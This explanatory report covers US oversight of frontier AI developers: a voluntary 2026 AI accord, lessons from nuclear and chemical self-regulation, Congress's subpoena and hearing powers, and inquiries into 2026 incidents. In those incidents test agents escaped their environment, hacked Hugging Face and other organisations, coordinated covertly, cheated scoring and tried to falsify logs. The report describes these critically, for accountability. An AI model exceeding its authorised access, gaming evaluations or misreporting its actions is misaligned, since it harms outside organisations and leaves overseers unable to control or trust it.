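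The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that the companies wrote that they were committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required" and that it might make sense to turn them into law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The support for outside auditors was a real change for an administration that had resisted new AI rules. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, had earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

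But the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public, or even the government, what the auditor found.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed on when they met on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due.

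Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, replied that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He was right, and the history of Anthropic's pause commitment shows how a company can do this openly and with a respectable reason. The same objection applies to every voluntary commitment, though, and this accord improves on the 2023 one by setting dates. In January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw enough to be useful.

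### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

Self-regulation has worked better in some industries than in others, and American nuclear operators are the usual example of success. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant, watch people work and grade the plant. The chief executives learn each other's grades at an annual meeting. The industry's insurer requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

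Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competitors for prestige and capital would put up with this. The accident at Three Mile Island had damaged every operator, and they all thought another bad accident anywhere could end the industry. They also mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little to lose by teaching each other how to run a plant safely.

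Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning report, and the company's top executives left. Nuclear safety improved greatly over this period, but the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much the peer reviews contributed.

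The chemical industry tried a weaker approach after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. At first it had no outside inspection or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies could apparently join for the reputation and leave the work to others. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

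The nuclear scheme worked partly because utilities suffered for each other's failures. AI developers do too, since the Hugging Face incident brought political trouble for the whole industry. But they sell to the same customers, so they can also gain from a rival's disgrace, and they have trade secrets that utilities did not. Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. The United States has no federal AI regulator that could do to a developer what the nuclear regulator did to Peach Bottom. The accord lets companies choose their auditors and states no penalty, so it looks more like Responsible Care after it added certification than like the nuclear institute.

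A more promising idea, from the companies themselves, is for rivals to test each other's models. Musk proposed in September that competing developers do this before release, and Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong reason to look for them. But the agreement as negotiated would cover only models already on sale, so it would not have covered the model that reached the internet in September, which was still in training.

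## How does a congressional hearing get information out of a company?

The voluntary commitments gave nobody outside the companies the power to demand an answer, but a congressional committee can order a developer to hand over internal documents and send people to testify under oath. Committees normally start by asking, and in the best-known AI hearings and inquiries of 2023 to 2025 they never went further.

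### From a letter to a hearing

A committee can investigate only subjects within its jurisdiction, which House or Senate rules define. The rules describe these subjects broadly, so several committees can investigate the same company, according to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service. The Commerce Committee might question an AI company about its products, the Judiciary Committee about liability and the Homeland Security Committee about cyberattacks. Committees rarely coordinate, so each could get only part of the information.

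The inquiry must also serve a legislative purpose, which is an easy test to pass. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a Senate committee was looking into why the Attorney General, Harry Daugherty, had not prosecuted certain people after the Teapot Dome oil scandal. His brother Mally, who held no public office, refused to testify. A lower court sided with Mally because it thought the senators were trying to put the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Congress could pass laws about how the Justice Department works and that the testimony could help it do so. The Court presumed that this was the senators' real aim. Congress could also pass laws about frontier AI, so a committee may investigate how companies test their models before anyone has drafted a bill, without having to predict what it will find.

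Committee staff do most of the work, and the public rarely sees it. They call the company, ask for a briefing, or send a letter with numbered questions and a deadline. They may also request documents. The hard part is knowing what to ask for. A request for "all documents about safety" could bring in more paper than a small staff can read. A more useful request would be for the memo in which executives approved a release, the test results they had in front of them, and any written objections from employees. But staff have to learn that such a memo exists, and often only a person can tell them. Investigators discovered President Nixon's recordings of his Oval Office conversations by following up a remark from one White House aide and questioning another.

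Committee staff can question people in a transcribed interview, which is private and voluntary, or in a deposition, which is formal and under oath. In either, a committee lawyer can spend hours questioning the engineer who ran a test, with no cameras present. Nearly every standing House committee could take depositions in the 2025–26 Congress. Fewer Senate committees can. The manual lists Commerce and Homeland Security among the Senate committees that appear to have this power. It does not list Judiciary, whose technology subcommittee held three of the four AI hearings described below.

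For a public hearing, the committee invites witnesses, who usually submit a written statement in advance and read out a shorter one. Some committees put witnesses under oath. Members take turns to ask questions. House members get up to five minutes with each witness, and senators had seven when Sam Altman of OpenAI first testified about AI, on 16 May 2023. Afterwards, members can send written "questions for the record". Four senators sent them to Altman, and his replies appear in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Written replies can include details that a witness could not remember on the spot. But the company has time to draft them carefully, and members cannot interrupt when an answer misses the point.

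### Who can force an answer

If a company doesn't provide information voluntarily, a committee can issue a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) says that individual members, including the ranking member (the minority party's senior member on a committee), have no authority to open an official investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena. Even a senator in the majority needs the committee's authority to do these things. The minority can call some witnesses, and any member can write to a company, as Bernie Sanders did in August 2026, but the company doesn't have to respond.

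In the House, most committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue one without the ranking member's consent. In other Senate committees, the majority can usually still issue a subpoena by committee vote. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* notes that these votes are subject to notice, quorum and voting rules. In both chambers, the minority can't compel a company to provide information if the majority objects, so a company on good terms with the majority party may receive only letters until the next election.

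A company can resist a subpoena on several grounds, including that the committee has not shown why its questions are relevant. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), a union organiser told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to name former Communists. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating or how the questions related to it. The Court said that all citizens have a duty to cooperate with a proper inquiry, but that Congress has no general power to expose people's private affairs "for the sake of exposure". A committee investigating an AI company should therefore state its subject at the start and be prepared to explain why each question is relevant if the witness objects.

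Witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves. Lawyer-client confidentiality is weaker protection than in court, because Congress has generally held that its committees may decide whether to respect it. A passing remark by the Supreme Court in 2020 may conflict with this. So a developer that sends embarrassing safety reviews through its lawyers may still have to give them to a committee.

When a company refuses, Congress has two main options. The House or Senate can refer the case to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. But the department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents. A committee can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, and anyone who defies that order is in contempt of court as well. Congress has also sent its Sergeant at Arms to arrest witnesses,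 as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty, though neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s.

Going to court has worked against a technology company. In October 2015 the Senate's investigations subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. Its chief executive refused to hand them over. The Senate voted 96–0 the following March to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply in August. In January 2017 the subcommittee published a report, based on the company's own records, showing that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that children were for sale and then published the adverts. The process took 15 months. A frontier AI model could be several generations out of date by then, so a developer might gain a lot by delaying.

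Lying to Congress is a crime whether or not the witness is under oath. A witness commits perjury by deliberately lying under oath about something material while enough committee members are present. A separate law covers unsworn lies in any investigation or review conducted under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. That law probably doesn't cover false answers to letters from individual members.

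| Demand | Must the company or witness comply? | Maximum prison term for a deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from one member | No | Possibly none |
| Committee letter or staff interview | No | Five years |
| Hearing, by invitation | No | Five years |
| Subpoena | Yes, unless a valid privilege or other legal excuse applies | Five years, and up to one more for refusing to comply |

Congress can only recommend a prosecution for lying, and prosecutors need a clear falsehood. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman said under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy replied "That's interesting" and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. OpenAI later disclosed on its website that Altman had a small interest through an investment fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. His answer hardly looks like perjury, since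 people often use "equity" to mean shares they own directly. Kennedy could have settled the matter by asking whether Altman had any financial interest in OpenAI, directly or through a fund.

### Short turns, vague questions and the wrong witnesses

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, said his own biggest nightmare was job losses, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Pressed again, Altman said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". This was still vague, and Blumenthal's turn ended there. Nobody asked what kind of harm he meant,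 how likely he thought it was, or what OpenAI had found in its tests.

Senator Chris Coons asked Sam Altman how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release, but he combined this with a question about a particular training method. Altman explained why OpenAI releases models at all and said that GPT-4 had gone through more than six months of checks. With two and a half minutes left, Coons steered him back to the training method. Altman therefore never had to state OpenAI's standard for "safe enough", name the person who applied it or say whether any model had failed. A senator could have asked about all three in an hour, or in seven minutes by keeping to a single narrow question.

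Kennedy got more by insisting on plain English and asking each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a licensing agency, tests that a model must pass before release (such as whether it can copy itself and escape), and independent audits. These proposals were concrete enough to turn into a bill. Kennedy then asked whether there were people qualified to run such a system, and Altman offered to send recommendations. The exchange shows how much Congress depended on the industry for expertise, though a regulated company should not be the main source of candidates to run its regulator.

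In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientists and engineers to advise members. It can still call on other support staff and outside academics, but they can't prepare every member for every hearing. Without that help, a senator may not know that "How many attempts did the testers make, and on which version?" is a much better question than "Did you test the model?"

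Companies also choose whom to send, and the best witness on a model's behaviour is often someone the public has never heard of. IBM's witness in May 2023 was its chief privacy and trust officer, who could describe the company's policies but was a less obvious person to ask about a failed test. In 2017, when Congress investigated Russian interference on social media, Facebook, Google and Twitter sent lawyers. Sending the chief executive doesn't solve the problem. Altman told senators that questions about legal liability, warfare and privacy law were outside his expertise. Those were fair answers, but the committee would have needed other witnesses to address those questions.

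Closed sessions give people more time to speak frankly and protect details that would help an attacker, but they leave the public dependent on whatever the members choose to repeat. In late 2026, House committees arranged to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, privately about export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a running record of lawmakers' plans, quotes the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, who called the interview critical but said that it "should not replace a public hearing". Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that his committee had been left out.

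Research supports some of the cynicism about hearings. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park analysed transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She measured grandstanding by having people rate how much a sample of members' statements sent a political message instead of seeking information, then trained software to score the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had little power over legislation, such as when they were in the minority and the other party also held the presidency. In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), she found that members who grandstanded more gained votes at the next election.

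Hearings can also inform legislators. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of about 74,000 hearings and 755,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness supply much more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations influence whom committees invite. The choice of witnesses may therefore determine how much members learn from a hearing. However, counting witnesses and scoring speeches can't show whether members changed their minds, and a dramatic exchange can matter later even if nobody in the room learns anything from it, as happened with tobacco.

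### The tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified together under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. They said they did not believe nicotine was addictive. They also denied manipulating its level to keep smokers hooked, and several said they were not convinced that smoking caused fatal disease. The companies had taken the same position for decades.

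Waxman also wanted documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994) reports that executives reluctantly agreed to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memos. When James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to provide anything containing trade secrets, the subcommittee threatened him with a subpoena. William Campbell of Philip Morris called the session "theater bordering on circus". He had a point, but the hearing also put seven specific denials on the record, each from an executive who could go to prison for lying.

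Almost immediately after the executives' denials at the hearing, secret files leaked suggesting that top executives at Brown & Williamson and its parent company had known by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*. A paralegal who had worked on the company's files had copied thousands of pages, including a 1963 document in which the company's own lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". The documents alone would have been evidence only of old secrets, and without them the denials would have remained an implausible opinion. Together they showed a contradiction, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

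The department dropped the investigation after five years without charging any of the big companies or their top executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.’ Years-Long Battle With Tobacco Firms Nears an End*. Its only conviction was of a small company in Oakland, for a misdemeanour (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Part of the difficulty was probably that the executives had testified about what they believed, and it is hard to prove that someone doesn't believe something. A false answer would have been much riskier if the question had been about a fact, such as "Has any scientist at your company told you in writing that nicotine is addictive?"

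The larger consequences came through the civil courts. In 1998 the industry agreed to pay the states $246 billion. The federal government sued the following year, and in 2006 a judge found most of the big companies liable for fraud and racketeering. By then, an appeals court had already ruled out the government's demand for $280 billion of past profits. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009, 15 years after the hearing.

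One reason for the delay was that control of the committee's subpoena power changed. Republicans won the House seven months after the hearing, and Thomas Bliley of Virginia, a tobacco-growing state, became the committee's chairman. He had been the industry's main defender on the subcommittee, and he ended its investigation. But by 1998 the political mood had changed so much that Bliley himself subpoenaed and published about 39,000 industry documents, many of which the companies' lawyers had claimed were confidential.

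### What Congress learned about AI from 2023 to 2025

No comparable set of internal documents has come out that could be used to check what AI executives told Congress in these years. The tone was also very different. Waxman had berated his witnesses, but in May 2023 Senator Dick Durbin marvelled that companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them".

That hearing revealed few new facts. Altman testified that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He had already said at a public event in April that it wasn't training GPT-5, so his testimony added only the six-month figure and the fact that he was under oath. OpenAI could also have trained a stronger system under another name, so a question about how much computing power it planned to use would have been harder to sidestep.

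The most important result was political, Altman's endorsement of a federal agency that could license the most capable models and revoke the licences. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker supported a federal AI agency, so the idea had backing from both parties. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Blumenthal and his Republican partner, Josh Hawley, published a licensing framework that September, but Congress did not enact it.

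Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023 and brought more evidence. He forecast that AI could help with large biological attacks within two or three years, and described a study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts found that existing models could already supply some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. The public thus learned something about what a company had seen in its own tests. Anthropic kept the details confidential because they might help an attacker, so senators could not judge from the testimony alone how much the models added to a good textbook. They could have asked for a classified briefing and then reported whether the evidence justified the warning. Licensing and testing under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have addressed the danger, but Congress did not enact it.

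From September to December 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, ran nine "AI Insight Forums". At the first, Altman, Zuckerberg, Musk and other executives met in private with critics of the industry. Senators could attend but could not question the guests directly. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. The question was too broad to commit anyone to a particular policy, since a subsidy and a ban are both roles for government. Participants' written statements were published, but the discussion was not. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and left most decisions about safety rules to committees. The forums may have educated the senators who came, but they gave the public almost no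 way to hold the companies to what they had said.

A letter produced more information. In July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent OpenAI 12 questions, including whether it would honour its promise of computing power for safety research, let the government test its next major model before release, and stop enforcing agreements that kept former employees from criticising it. In its reply and a public post by Altman, OpenAI disclosed that it was negotiating to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. It also described the promised 20% of its computing power as covering safety work across the whole company, although it had originally promised that share to a team it had since dissolved.

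That is a much easier promise to keep, because it can include making existing products safer. The senators learned this only because they asked about one specific commitment. But they could not check the figure, and they did not get a committee to demand the records. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute that August, although the negotiations had begun before the letter.

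In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, who had been a researcher at OpenAI, testified that for long periods, security flaws would have allowed him and hundreds of other engineers to get around the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was probably the most important new claim in any of the AI hearings, because it was specific, it concerned national security, and OpenAI could have confirmed or refuted it from its own records. A committee could have subpoenaed those records to find out when the flaws existed and who knew about them, but none did. The hearing did add to the case for protecting whistleblowers, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to do that in May 2025.

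By then, Republicans controlled the Senate, and the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman testified beside executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. The questions were largely about energy, chips and China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company did not let its employees use the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The executives also argued against a patchwork of state laws. Within weeks, the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Many Republicans already favoured the idea, so the executives' testimony had at most helped it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

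Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, the first of his recommendations had been to create a licensing agency.

Altman's position had been changing before the 2025 hearing. In June 2023, a month after he asked for licensing, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws. At the hearing, Altman told Schatz that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

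The two statements don't fully contradict each other. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for models above a threshold, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for far more powerful systems than those of the day. Cruz also called the policy heavy-handed before asking him about it. But a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, and the models of 2025 were much closer to the threshold Altman had imagined than those of 2023. He may have changed his mind, adjusted to a different audience, or supported licensing mainly while it was unlikely to happen, and the transcripts don't show which. By September 2026 he was endorsing a version of Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development, so legislators who want to rely on a chief executive's support for a regulation should probably put that regulation in a bill quickly.

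### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the election result by saying "Lawyer up." The law firm Arnold & Porter warns its clients in *Lawyer Up* (2026) that requests Democrats sent as the minority over the past two years "may return with subpoena authority behind them".

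The most important change for AI companies may be in the Senate. In *The Table Is Set* (2026), Holland & Knight expects Maggie Hassan to lead the Homeland Security Committee and Blumenthal to lead its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Under the rules in force in 2026, these are the only two Senate panels whose chairs can issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent. Both also appear able to take depositions. Blumenthal has held AI hearings since 2023 from a subcommittee that had neither power. If the new Congress keeps these rules, he could subpoena a company's safety reviews and have staff question the engineers who wrote them before calling the chief executive to a public hearing.

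Hassan has advertised for investigators and for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. One adviser won't match a frontier developer's expertise, but someone who can notice what is missing from a system card could greatly improve a document request. The article lists safety incidents, model testing and liability as likely topics for committees' questions. The newsletter Punchbowl News, quoted in Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*, predicts that Democrats will want to question Altman and Amodei.

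However, AI will have to compete with other subjects for attention. Democrats have promised investigations of President Trump's businesses, immigration enforcement, the Epstein case and the cost of living, and many of their plans for technology companies concern the companies' dealings with the administration. Committee members could spend a whole hearing asking Zuckerberg or Musk about his relationship with Trump and never ask how his company's models behave in tests.

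Enforcement will also depend partly on Trump, because his Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute an executive for contempt or for lying to Congress. It may not be eager to help a Democratic committee against a company the president likes. The Senate can go to court itself instead, since a federal statute allows it to enforce subpoenas against private companies. The House has no equivalent statute, although courts have enforced its subpoenas before. If a developer fought as hard as Backpage did, a subpoena issued in January 2027 might produce a report in the spring of 2028, still leaving the new majority several months to act on it before the next election.

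## What did Congress find out about the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta later reported incidents of their own. In response, members of Congress sent OpenAI and Anthropic more than 60 numbered questions and held a Senate hearing. They learned little beyond what the companies had already published or promised to publish, though the letters did show which questions the companies preferred not to answer.

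### What was public before Congress asked

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions about the incident before the company promised on 24 July to publish a technical report "for everyone", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement on 29 July to add that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved.

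OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It searched more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet, and found three in which they had hacked other organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest was from April.

The first official demands came from people with more power than the House Democrats who later wrote the best-known letters. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The next day, a group of state attorneys general sent their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which told the company to preserve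 its records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards on testing. They warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to do so and the matter went to court.

### Casar's letters of 10 August

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 10 August. He asked both to publish the logs of the incidents and to answer his questions by 24 August. The OpenAI letter had 23 questions and the signatures of 28 other House Democrats (Representative Casar's office, 2026). The Anthropic letter had 17 questions (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Common Dreams reports that on the same day, Casar and 18 colleagues asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives. As members of the minority, they could not call hearings themselves.

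Several of the questions were much better than the ones Altman had faced in 2023. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised bounds, for example by entering a system without permission or disabling its monitoring, and how many of those events it had disclosed to a government, to anyone affected or to the public. He asked OpenAI nearly the same question. This was probably the most important question in either letter, because outsiders cannot see internal deployment and the answer would be a number that people could compare between companies and from year to year.

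Anthropic had classified its three incidents as operational failures, not alignment failures, on the grounds that the models wrongly believed the internet they had reached was simulated. Its published evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning. Casar cited an earlier Anthropic paper which found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. He also asked whether the company had tested in any other way whether the models believed this.

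Casar also tried to hold OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework. According to his letter, OpenAI released a model in February 2026 that it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, but left out safeguards against misalignment that the framework prescribed. OpenAI justified this by saying the model could not act autonomously for long periods, although it acknowledged that month that it had no robust way to measure this ability. He asked how the company would comply now that its agents had plainly shown such autonomy.

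Other demands were weaker. Casar asked both companies to guarantee that nothing like this would happen again, which no developer could honestly do. His demand for public logs was also easy to resist, because records of a successful attack may show others how to repeat it. If he had asked for confidential access for a few qualified staff, a refusal would have been harder to defend.

### The two reports of 26 August

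OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, along with a 91-page assessment by METR and Redwood, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These reports answered many of Casar's questions, though neither was addressed to him.

OpenAI summarised its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had been taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board, pooled their efforts and looked for ways to cheat. Most already had the answer they needed, so the attack on Hugging Face did nothing for their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI also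 found that similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced it.

OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They fixed the faults they had found, and the company restarted its tests. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

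OpenAI could have kept most of this to itself, but its report was still a company's account of its own failure, and the outside assessment could check only part of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that assessment in unusual detail. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to clarify how it had built the datasets and to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI set the data window at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, which is why some critics complained of a single week of data while Casar complained of two and a half.

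The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits to run AI models in their experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and it let them quote at most 30 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI commented on their draft, and they changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They knew that a report the company disliked might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

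That candour makes the assessment more believable. It also shows a drawback of relying on invitations, since a regulator with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about being let back in.

With this access, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Agents went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, although the researchers found only small-scale falsification.

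The researchers could not establish whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had excluded from the scope the earlier incidents during training and the six days after 13 July in which agents attacked its internal systems. The company's investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope, and the researchers did not see its report before publication. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR has since listed what a thorough investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

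### The replies, and what Casar made of them

Anthropic replied to Casar on 24 August, the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. OpenAI wrote that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", monitoring its agents more closely, and making it harder for them to reach the internet during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in public. For much of the rest, OpenAI referred Casar to its conference presentation, its blog post and the reports of 26 August.

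Casar wrote back to both companies on 2 September, calling each response "insufficient" and setting a new deadline of 15 September. His letters give a critic's account of the replies, but *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, links to the originals so readers can check his account. The table draws on Casar (2026) for OpenAI and Casar (2026) for Anthropic. It also includes the answers in OpenAI's published account.

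| Company | Question asked | Answer given | What stayed unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will you publish the logs? | No logs, but references to published reports | What the full records contain |
| OpenAI | When did you discover the attack? | An alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Who knew what when the tests restarted in July |
| OpenAI | How often have models reached the internet from training or tests without permission? | A footnote mentioning earlier activity in May and June | The number |
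| OpenAI | How often did internally deployed models exceed their authority in the past year? | None | The number, and how many cases OpenAI disclosed |
| OpenAI | How did you classify these models under your Preparedness Framework? | None | The level, the date, who decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
| OpenAI | What were the agents told to do, and how were they scored? | A description in both reports | The actual instructions and scoring incentives |
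| OpenAI | Did earlier tests include cases of disconnected monitoring, as Reuters reported? | Neither confirmed nor denied | Whether it happened |
| Anthropic | How often did internally deployed models exceed their authority in the past year? | None | The number, how many cases Anthropic disclosed, and which systems a compromised model could reach |
| Anthropic | Have you found every incident? | Three, in 141,006 test runs | Which models and dates the search covered, and whether there were others |
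| Anthropic | Did the models really believe the internet was simulated? | Anthropic had run follow-up experiments | Most of the results |
| Anthropic | How did a model try to obtain money? | No full answer | The methods, and how close it came |

Casar's letter and the Reuters account both contradict Mother Jones's report that OpenAI eventually handed over some of the logs. Casar would also have had little reason to complain so strongly about missing logs if he had just received some.

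Both companies could give good reasons for withholding raw logs, but those reasons don't apply to most of the other gaps. Disclosing the number of incidents, or the date on which OpenAI classified a model, wouldn't help anyone attack a network. The companies may not have had a reliable count, because nobody had been looking for every kind of unauthorised action. If so, they could have told Casar, and that would have been an important answer.

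On 10 August, the only published support for Anthropic's claim about the models' beliefs was their written reasoning. In its reply to Casar two weeks later, Anthropic said it had also run experiments to test the claim. It disclosed very little about the results, and Casar asked it to publish them. He quoted Anthropic's finding that one model, Mythos 5, had correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This finding somewhat weakens the distinction between an operational failure and an alignment failure, because a well-aligned model that saw it might be attacking a real organisation would presumably stop and ask.

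OpenAI had admitted in its report that staff noticed warning signs in May, so Casar asked Anthropic again whether anyone there or at Irregular, the outside company that ran Anthropic's tests, had noticed anything odd before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. He also asked whether anyone had been responsible for reading the network logs.

### Three senators write to OpenAI

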